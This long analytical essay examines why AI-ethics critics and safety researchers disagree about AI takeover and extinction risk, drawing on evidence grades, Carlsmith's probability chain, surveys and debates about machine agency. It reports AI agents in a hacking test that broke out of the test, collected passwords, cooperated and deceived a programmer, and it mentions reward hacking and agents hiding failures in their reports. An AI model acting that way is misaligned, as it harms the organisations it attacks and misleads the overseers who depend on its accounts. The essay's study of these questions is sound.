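Someone who took the "stochastic parrot" literally would not have expected hundreds of programs to divide up the work of an attack and find previously unknown flaws. Khlaaf's doubt that generative AI can handle situations nobody planned for also looks weaker, at least for software. The blogger Sean Goedecke says people who held the parrot view were still mocking the idea of working agents in spring 2025, whereas people who think of AI as human-like could have foreseen agents that cooperate, form hierarchies and argue (Goedecke 2026, *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*). But he counts both the agents that joined in and those that refused as successes for his theory, so it didn't predict much.

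His charge is also unfair to Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In 2025, she and her colleagues at Hugging Face warned that agents might get around their safeguards.

Security practitioners would have correctly predicted, without any theory of AI, that a company running hacking software with reduced safeguards would sooner or later have an accident. But that prediction is about the company, and nobody could have inferred from it that separate agents would start working together, or that one would invent people to win an argument with a programmer.

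The safety community has the best claim to have predicted the behaviour. Its researchers have written for a decade about reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's example is an old program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting points. AISI says that deception as a by-product of pursuing a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently, which implies that someone had proposed the idea before it was observed. There was also a trace of instrumental convergence, as some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But OpenAI had set them a hacking test, and collecting access is most of what hackers do, which weakens this evidence.

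The details surprised safety researchers too. Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but they had already found a way to get them. Many continued for days on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check their method, and the extra work did not improve their scores. They also interfered with one another and left behind more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas the machines in *AI 2027* are much better organised.

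The continuity hypothesis of "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the next incidents will be somewhat worse but still clumsy enough to catch. Cotra fears that later swarms will hide better and that companies may hide the problem rather than fix it, so there may never be another warning as clear as this one. The cases reported so far can't show which prediction is right, because an agent that had covered its tracks well wouldn't be among them.

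## Does the line follow evidence and a known causal path?

Critics who call AI takeover science fiction usually say they are following the evidence. Police have arrested innocent people because of face recognition, whereas no machine has ever seized power. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, object that warnings of extinction could draw attention and money towards "hypothetical risks of a hypothetical technology that does not exist". They contrast these with discrimination and biometric mass surveillance, which researchers have already documented. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, partly agrees, although his company builds the technology. He thinks some of the least sensible people worried about AI became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

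If evidence explains where critics draw the line, they should accept the best-supported risks, reject the worst-supported ones, and change their minds when the support changes.

### Four grades of support

The support for a risk can be of four grades:

- Documented harm: identifiable people or organisations have already suffered it.
- Demonstrated component: the whole harm hasn't happened, but people have observed an essential step, either in the world or in a test.
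- Stated path: someone has set out how the harm would come about, but nobody has observed the steps that depend on AI.
- Bare possibility: nobody has ruled the harm out, and nobody has set out the steps in any detail.

A grade isn't a probability. A documented harm can be rare, and a bare possibility could turn out to be likely.

| Risk | Critics' position | Support at that time | Support at the end of 2026 |
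|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by authoritarian governments | Accepted: Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Documented harm | Documented harm |
| Weapons that choose their own victims | Accepted: ICRAC's founders, 2009 | Stated path | Demonstrated component, perhaps documented harm |
| Mass killing with cheap autonomous weapons | Accepted: LeCun, Etzioni and other signatories, 2015 | Demonstrated component | Demonstrated component |
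| Nuclear war started by a faulty AI system | Accepted: Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Stated path | Demonstrated component, but only in war games |
| Biological attack with AI help | Dismissed: Alkhatib and Bender, 2024. Accepted: Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026 | Stated path in 2024, demonstrated component in 2026 | Demonstrated component |
| Cyberattack by AI agents acting on their own | Accepted: Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026 | Documented harm | Documented harm |
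| AI agents that deceive people or get around safeguards | Ridiculed: Bender and Hanna, 2024. Accepted: Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | Demonstrated component | Documented harm |
| AI takeover | Rejected: LeCun and Zador, 2019, and LeCun again in 2026 | Stated path in 2019 | Demonstrated component |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Rejected: Whittaker and Bender, 2023 | Bare possibility | Stated path |

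Some of these grades are close calls. Takeover's grade goes up because the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test, worked together and collected passwords. Platformer called the attack the first publicly known one of its kind. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore still stop them by shutting down its machines. An AI system trying to take over would have to prevent such a shutdown early on.

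Biological attack is another awkward case. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), Anthropic has made public five cases of people who concealed which country they were in and wanted Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or a toxin. These cases are alarming, but the users may have hidden their countries only to get around a ban on using Claude there. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) also reports that turning advice into a working weapon still takes expert skill. The argument that part of this risk has been demonstrated rests mostly on the tests in which language models made novices much better at biology problems on a computer.

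Critics' views on the risks at the top and bottom of the table fit their explanation. They accept the risk of surveillance, which has already put people in camps, and they are most scornful of extinction, which had the weakest support when they rejected it. Kapoor and Narayanan also shifted in line with that explanation, putting cyberattack first on their list after AI agents had carried one out.

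The cases in the middle fit much less well. ICRAC's founders started campaigning when they had little more than a prediction and some military planning documents. Richards and colleagues accepted that AI could start a nuclear war, though no AI system had ever come close to doing so (the computers involved in the false alarm of 1980 weren't AI). But Bender and Hanna mocked the search for deceptive models years after researchers had watched programs cheat at boat-racing games. That cheating was about as much evidence for deceptive models as the 2015 letter had for mass killing by drones. And LeCun said much the same about AI takeover in October 2026 as he had in 2019, although the evidence had changed since then.

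Critics could defend their explanation by comparing what each risk still requires. In 2009, an autonomous weapon needed better cameras, better recognition software and cheaper aircraft, and engineers were already improving all of these. An AI takeover needs a system that can outwit people for a long time while they try to stop it, and nobody has built anything like that. It is reasonable to trust a forecast more when it depends only on familiar technology getting cheaper and better. But which extrapolations look ordinary is a matter of judgment, and people can disagree about it even when they have the same evidence.

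### Case files and laboratory tests

The two camps also collect different kinds of evidence. AI ethics researchers tend to start with one person's case. Porcha Woodruff's arrest, for example, left police records, and she could describe what happened to her. These researchers also audit products, as Gebru and Buolamwini did with face recognition, and anyone who doubts an audit can repeat it on the same photographs.

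The main weakness of this method is that it can find only harms that have already happened and been noticed. In June 2026, a researcher who relied on case files would have found no cases of AI agents breaking into companies that no human had told them to attack. That absence couldn't have shown whether agents were capable of it. Case files are also a poor measure of how common a harm is. Nobody can work out from fifteen known wrongful arrests how often face recognition misleads the police, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran.

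Safety researchers look for dangers before anyone gets hurt, either by watching what models do in invented situations or by extending a trend in what models can do. The main complaint is that behaviour in a test may not carry over to the real world. A model that fires missiles in a game with a deadline may simply be playing the game. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about exams, which they say measure real work so badly that you can't tell from a model's marks whether it will replace workers. Extending a trend has the further problem that the trend may stop.

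Neither camp relies only on its own kind of evidence. Bender and Hanna were extrapolating when they worried that chatbots might spread from Pentagon desktops to nuclear forces. The attack on Hugging Face began as a laboratory test and ended with a named victim and a report to law enforcement. Regulators also don't always wait for victims before treating a risk as serious. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

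### Carlsmith's six steps

Safety researchers often assign a probability to a stated causal path. The most careful early example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and guessed the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

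| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
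| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Halving the probability of any one step halves the total. Only steps 3 and 5 can each more than double it on their own, because they have the lowest probabilities. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act, so someone repeating the exercise today might treat the first two steps as nearly certain. That would raise the total to about 9.9 percent, with no change to the steps that critics dispute most.

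LeCun would presumably dispute step 3, since he thinks competent designers can build machines that obey. If he gave that step a probability of 4 percent instead of 40, the overall probability would fall to 0.5 percent. Marcus's objection to extinction stories matters less here, because step 5 requires only that humans permanently lose power.

Taking ten percentage points off every step lowers the total to 1.6 percent. Adding ten points to each of the first five steps and raising the last to 100 percent brings it to 12.7 percent. Two people could therefore disagree slightly about every step and reach totals that differ eightfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses himself, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood".

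Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. When he left to work on Claude's character in November 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). The newer figure isn't tied to 2070 or to the six steps, so it isn't quite a revision of the earlier estimate.

### More steps and more routes

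Splitting a story into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If someone divides a story into twenty steps and gives each a 90 percent chance, the whole story gets a 12 percent chance. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version with three steps, which came to 65% × 35% × 20%, again roughly 5 percent. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to his original numbers. Others divide the argument into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes the precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training.

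The chain also describes only one way for things to go wrong. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound, because AI systems might seek power even if one of the six steps were false. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

Having several routes to catastrophe could make the total risk much higher, depending on how independent the routes are. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. But the routes probably aren't independent. If they all require people to lose control of their AI systems, and people turn out to be good at keeping it, all five fail. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the total stays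 at 5 percent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reaches a lower figure by treating the uncertainty in each step differently. His best estimate is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. He argues that averages mislead when the guesses span several orders of magnitude. Suppose that, of ten equally plausible sets of assumptions, nine give a risk of 1 percent and one gives 41 percent. The average is 5 percent, but that isn't a typical result. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would still want the average, because the bad case contributes most of the expected deaths.

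### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk's probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can use thousands of recorded small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Physics and nuclear test data help show how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments behave. That leaves personal judgment, which the two critics describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

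The guesses vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary political questions, was 0.38 percent.

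A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet with a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

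These arguments are convincing against any law that depends on the risk being 10 percent rather than 1 percent, but they don't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about something that has never happened. Their main reason for putting the burden of proof on the other side is the political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Carlsmith used his numbers for a more modest purpose, to let readers see which step they disagreed with.

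Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that giving probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who forecasts AI progress well. She sees probabilities as an addition to scenario planning. Her accountability argument is strongest for questions settled within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

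### Would an accepted risk pass?

Some of the dangers that critics accept also do poorly on the same tests. When LeCun signed the autonomous weapons letter in 2015, no terrorist or warlord had ever massacred people with autonomous drones, so there were no past cases to count. There was also no theory for calculating what arms makers and terrorists would do, so he could rely only on judgment.

Suppose we apply Carlsmith's method to a drone massacre, with made-up numbers: a 50 percent chance that armies mass-produce cheap killer drones, a 50 percent chance that the drones then reach someone who wants a massacre, a 30 percent chance that defences fail, and a 30 percent chance that the attack goes ahead. The result is 2.3 percent, but it falls to 0.6 percent if every step is ten points lower and rises to 5.8 percent if every step is ten points higher. This makes the estimate even more sensitive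 to small changes than Carlsmith's. An estimate for a nuclear war started by faulty AI would be no more robust. Wrongful arrests and the camps in Xinjiang would pass this test easily, but they have already happened and don't need a forecast.

People rightly took the signatories seriously without asking for a probability, because they had described a plausible path to something terrible and a way to block it. So the lack of a reliable probability does not make takeover science fiction.

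Critics can fairly reply that the remedies differ in how much people would have to give up. A ban on autonomous weapons would restrain armies but require very little sacrifice from ordinary people, and keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would require even less. Stopping AI development would mean giving up a great deal, including new medicines, so it needs better evidence. This is a better reason to reject a moratorium than to call the danger a fantasy.

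### Where the arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) tries to measure what people disagree about when they argue over AI risk. The study uses nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which cover April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models also filled in premises that a speaker had left unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

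This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The team paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. For each contradiction, the team then used the models to look for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement.

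Claims about causes made up 40 percent of the roots and forecasts another 26 percent, far more than their share of the premises. Current and past facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the roots. Values made up 11 percent of the roots. Arguments about jobs followed a similar pattern, with an even larger share of forecasts. Arguments about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and definitions, though there were too few to be sure.

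LeCun's dispute with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether humanity's habit of finding countermeasures helps when there is no second chance. The argument over "AI as Normal Technology" is similar. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

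The study suggests that the "known causal path" matters more than evidence about the present. Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, expressed the critics' line when he concluded that the risks of current AI come from unreliable systems and human misuse, rather than from systems that are too capable. The models classified this view as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. He and someone who fears an AI takeover could agree on everything existing systems do and still disagree about what happens next.

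One host chose all the guests, so the results may not apply to critics who work mainly through audits and advocacy. The episodes also end four months before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people new facts to argue about. Language models both extracted the arguments and compared them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but comparing arguments is harder than extracting them.

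The method is weakest on what counts as evidence, for which it has no separate category. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are speculation rather than science because they have no testable hypotheses. Yudkowsky described how an AI system might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself where nobody was watching. The models classified this as a factual disagreement about whether such arguments can be tested. Koçak and colleagues think the two men were partly arguing about what kind of claim is admissible, and more facts might not settle that.

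## Does the line follow beliefs about machine agency?

Nathalie Maréchal's remark that "the problem here is people" suggests another explanation. Critics may accept risks in which a person or an institution does the harm and reject those in which the machine does. That would explain why the same critic can fear a police force with face recognition and dismiss the idea of a computer that wants to rule the world. It might also explain why the incidents of 2026 changed so few minds, since no incident report can prove that a program wants anything.

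This simple form of the explanation doesn't fit several cases. Bender and Alkhatib made fun of the idea of a terrorist using a chatbot, even though the terrorist is a person. Richards and colleagues fear a nuclear accident in which the machine goes wrong and nobody means any harm. Kapoor and Narayanan consider cyberattacks by autonomous AI agents the most urgent danger on their list.

Perhaps critics reject a risk only if it requires agency attribution, which means describing a system as having its own goals, intentions or decisions. This narrower version works better because a faulty warning computer could start a war, and a drone could kill a bystander, without having goals. But it still doesn't explain the jokes about bioterrorism.

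### Autonomy without aims

Agency, in the sense that critics deny to machines, means having aims of one's own. Autonomy is how much people have left a machine to do by itself. A landmine has no aims, but it is completely autonomous in its one job, since it can explode after thirty years in a field with nobody supervising it. A recruit on a firing range has agency but little autonomy, because he has plans of his own but may not shoot until someone tells him to.

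Noel Sharkey could consistently campaign against killer robots while denying that they had wills of their own, because an autonomous weapon doesn't need one. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's worry about military AI is also about people. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) reports Suchman's argument that the US military confuses hitting a chosen target accurately with choosing the right target. For example, a missile can land within a metre of the man an officer picked even if the officer picked the wrong man.

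The distinction gets harder to draw as the task gets broader. A landmine's designer knows everything it will do, but someone who tells an AI agent to pass a hacking test leaves it to find the steps, and it may take some that nobody would have approved. A critic can fairly say that these are still the user's aims, badly specified, but that becomes less reassuring as people leave more of the task unspecified.

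### Form and meaning

Bender's main reason for denying that language models have intentions predates ChatGPT. She, Gebru and their co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model's training data contained only the forms, so the model could learn which words tend to go together but not what they meant. They described it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". People communicate by working out what someone is trying to tell them, which takes shared background and some idea of what the other person is thinking. The model had never shared thoughts with a listener, so they argued that its text had no intent behind it and that readers supplied the meaning themselves because they can't help imagining a speaker.

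They had some evidence for this. Models of the time did well on tests of language understanding, but researchers had altered the tests and shown that the models relied on accidental clues in the questions.

One of their examples shows the kind of harm this view leads people to expect. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic, translation software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The harm came about without any intent on the software's part, because the police took its fluent output for the man's own words.

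Language models have changed since 2021, and developers now also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check whether the answer works. Even models without this extra training do better than the parrot theory predicts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests resembling invented languages, in which a model could follow an instruction only by writing something that ordinary usage makes unlikely. In a made-up example, a rule might swap the words "hot" and "cold", and a model that merely copied common patterns would still write that fire is hot. Each rule in the study was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. The researchers call this proof that models can work with meaning, but "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding".

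Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writes that reducing large language models to stochastic parrots "is an insult to people's intelligence".

Bender hasn't changed her view. In her encyclopedia article she holds that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are still "only manipulating linguistic form", as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did in 1966. One of ELIZA's rules turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Replies like this were enough to make Weizenbaum's secretary ask him to leave the room while she used it. Bender suspects that people who see reasoning in today's models are making the secretary's mistake of imagining a mind behind the text. This explains well why chatbots seem to care about their users. It can't explain how a model writes a mathematical proof that passes a computer check, because the check doesn't depend on anyone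 imagining a mind.

The argument about intent has held up better than the argument about meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a strict version of the argument about meaning. If a friend says she is at the bank, her intention determines whether she means a riverbank or a place that handles money. The paper argues that a language model can't form such an intention, so its words have no meaning. It still accepts that the output is fluent, informative and useful.

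That concession matters for the argument about risk because meaningless text that can be useful can also be dangerous. A command that deletes a hospital's records does so even if nobody meant anything by it.

### Is there an "it"?

Suchman (2023) makes a more basic objection in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*. She doubts that "AI" names a single thing that could have or lack aims, and asks how everyone came to treat it as one, even while disagreeing about it. She thinks that this assumption attracts further investment and that controversy strengthens the assumption. People who argue over whether AI will save or destroy the world already share it. On this view, a critic who complains that AI is racist makes the same mistake as someone who fears that AI will rebel.

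Bender agrees about the word. She points out that people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and produce text. She says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that the common name lets salespeople use a chatbot's fluency to sell the others.

This is a good reason to distrust sentences that begin "AI will want". But the argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on treating "AI" as one general thing. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test were specific programs running on particular computers with particular permissions, so it makes sense to ask what they could have done next. Bender's point about separate purposes has also weakened, since one model can now translate, write software and describe a photograph.

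### Blaming the software

Critics also have a moral reason for refusing to describe software as an agent, and it may be the one they care about most. The 2021 paper complained that machine-made text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) extend the complaint to everyday phrases such as "the model creates realistic video", which they argue put the software "in the driver's seat" and hide the people who build and use it. They would rather ask what a model is good for than what it is good at. They borrow a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized colleagues for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The 2026 dispute over the word "rogue" continued this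 argument.

Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain how blame gets lost. So many people help to make and buy a computer system that none of them feels responsible. Software licences disclaim liability, everybody expects bugs, and the computer is easy to blame. One of Bender's examples is from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that, to prevent corruption, a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts. Bender thinks that if those decisions require judgment, elected politicians are shirking them.

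Even when people refuse to blame the machine, the company may still escape blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe the person nearest the accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, who takes the blame and so protects the company.

The moral argument is convincing about responsibility, but it doesn't help predict what a system will do. If a zoo leaves a cage open, the zoo is to blame for what the tiger does, but the people outside still need to know how tigers behave. Someone who fears an AI takeover can accept everything Bender and Inie say about blame without becoming less afraid.

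### Goals without a mind

A heat-seeking missile is dangerous because it is goal-directed, meaning that it keeps heading for the same result by whatever route is open. When the aircraft ahead of it turns, the missile turns too. It is dangerous even though it isn't conscious, has no wish to kill the pilot, and doesn't know what an aircraft is.

The safety community usually replies to critics that this kind of behaviour is enough to cause harm. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't need feelings to disable its off switch, and instrumental convergence doesn't depend on feelings either. This reply succeeds against anyone who says a takeover is impossible because machines don't understand or intend anything.

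It proves much less about whether a takeover is likely. A missile pursues one target for about a minute. A system that took over would have to pursue something its makers never wanted for months, in many different settings, and work around the people trying to correct it. OpenAI's agents worked for days and broke rules, which is well beyond what a missile does, but they were pursuing a score in a test OpenAI had set. Only experiments, not a theory of meaning, can settle how much further such behaviour extends.

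### A survey of tools and agents

The best figures on how beliefs about agency relate to worry come from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers.

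Field's respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the answers tended to go together, and Field describes two worldviews. People with the "controllable tool" view expect AI to have no goals of its own, think they can switch it off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

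| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
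| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The pattern fits the idea that people who see AI as a tool worry less. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a statement an AI ethics critic could have made. But the three professions hardly differ over whether machines will develop drives. They differ far more over the off switch, so they may disagree more about control than about agency.

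The two worldviews also overlap. If 43 percent think people overstate catastrophic risks and 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must think both. Correlated answers don't show that experts fall into two separate groups. The average answer to the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

Field suspects that many skeptics don't know the arguments. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

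Causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the correlations are also weak. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant difference in how much the texts changed people's minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that one good explanation would persuade skeptics.

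The sample is small, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so those figures probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded Field's work. Field also has his own view, comparing doubters to climate skeptics and writing that "AI safety skepticism could be catastrophic", though he warns against undue alarm too. Because he surveyed machine learning experts, his results apply more to technical skeptics like LeCun than to Gebru or Bender.

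### Margaret Mitchell's hard case

Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the 2021 paper with Bender and Gebru, and she still doesn't think AI systems have minds. In their 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, Mitchell and colleagues write that philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and reasons. AI systems aren't known to have any of these, they argue, so the systems seem to lack "the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency". The paper therefore discusses autonomy instead, and divides it into five levels.

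| Type of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When the program takes one path or another | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

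They conclude that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build the last kind. Safety researchers would recognize their reasons. Actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read a user's email and post online could publish a private letter. An agent that can use a computer as a person does could also delete files or impersonate its user without setting off an alarm.

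Mitchell and colleagues liken the first problem to instrumental convergence and to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The comparison is loose, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will seek power, while two harmless permissions can combine badly in a program that does not. Still, it is remarkable that Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, applies the safety community's best-known thought experiment to real products.

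Her position also answers the worry about blame. Bender and Inie might say that the table excuses the company by putting the machine in control at the top level. But Mitchell and colleagues write that people "cede human control", and whoever cedes control is responsible for doing so, even if they can't get it back.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. Users tire of the agent's repeated requests for permission and approve them without reading. Programmers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Agents can make mistakes even harder to spot by producing reports that hide their failures.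 And if a company trains its next model on careless approvals, that model may repeat the mistakes those users approved.

This supports one premise of the takeover argument, that people will be unable to stop the machines, without assuming that the machines are especially clever. It also weakens the "natural checkpoints" that Richards and colleagues rely on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose fairly modest remedies, such as deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and training people to notice their own fatigue, so they evidently think companies can still fix the problem.

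Mitchell hasn't predicted a takeover, and most of the harms she lists are things like drained bank accounts and leaked secrets, though the most extreme involve missile systems. But she wants to forbid a whole class of agents because they might escape human control, while Bender, who holds nearly the same view of what a language model is, made fun of researchers who tested models for deception. So denying that machines have minds can't be what decides which dangers a critic takes seriously, although it does make the usual story of a scheming machine easier to dismiss.

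## The charge that extinction talk distracts, sells and captures regulation

Many critics seem to care more about the effects of extinction talk than about what machines are. They say that it draws attention away from present harms, that it advertises AI products, and that AI companies use it to shape the law in their favour.

All three charges could be true even if the danger is real. A company that sells flood barriers, for example, profits from flood warnings but has no effect on the river. If the charges are right, people should check the warnings more carefully and perhaps spend their time on other things.

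### The distraction argument

In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give one of the more careful versions of the distraction argument. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, explained it in the university's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, where she said she was most concerned about "what's not being said." In her account, news outlets want clicks, and technology leaders with money at stake know that fear of a distant calamity can hide the harm their products do now. She said most people in the industry don't need to worry that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a loan or that a racist one will keep them in prison.

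She and her colleagues still want ethicists to discuss existential risk, but to weigh it against present harms and against AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists find high-risk patients. In a companion blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they suggest starting with the power of the largest AI companies.

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compared the editors to the NASA managers who overruled engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price also noted that people who dislike a warning often attack the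 motives of whoever gives it. He co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he isn't neutral. People can use his rule to decide when to take a danger seriously, but not how to divide their time between that danger and others.

The distraction argument has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how likely the disaster is, which critics seldom estimate. A ship's officer who keeps talking about icebergs distracts the crew from a broken stove only if there is no ice nearby. Calling the warning a distraction therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk.

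### What frightening headlines do to readers

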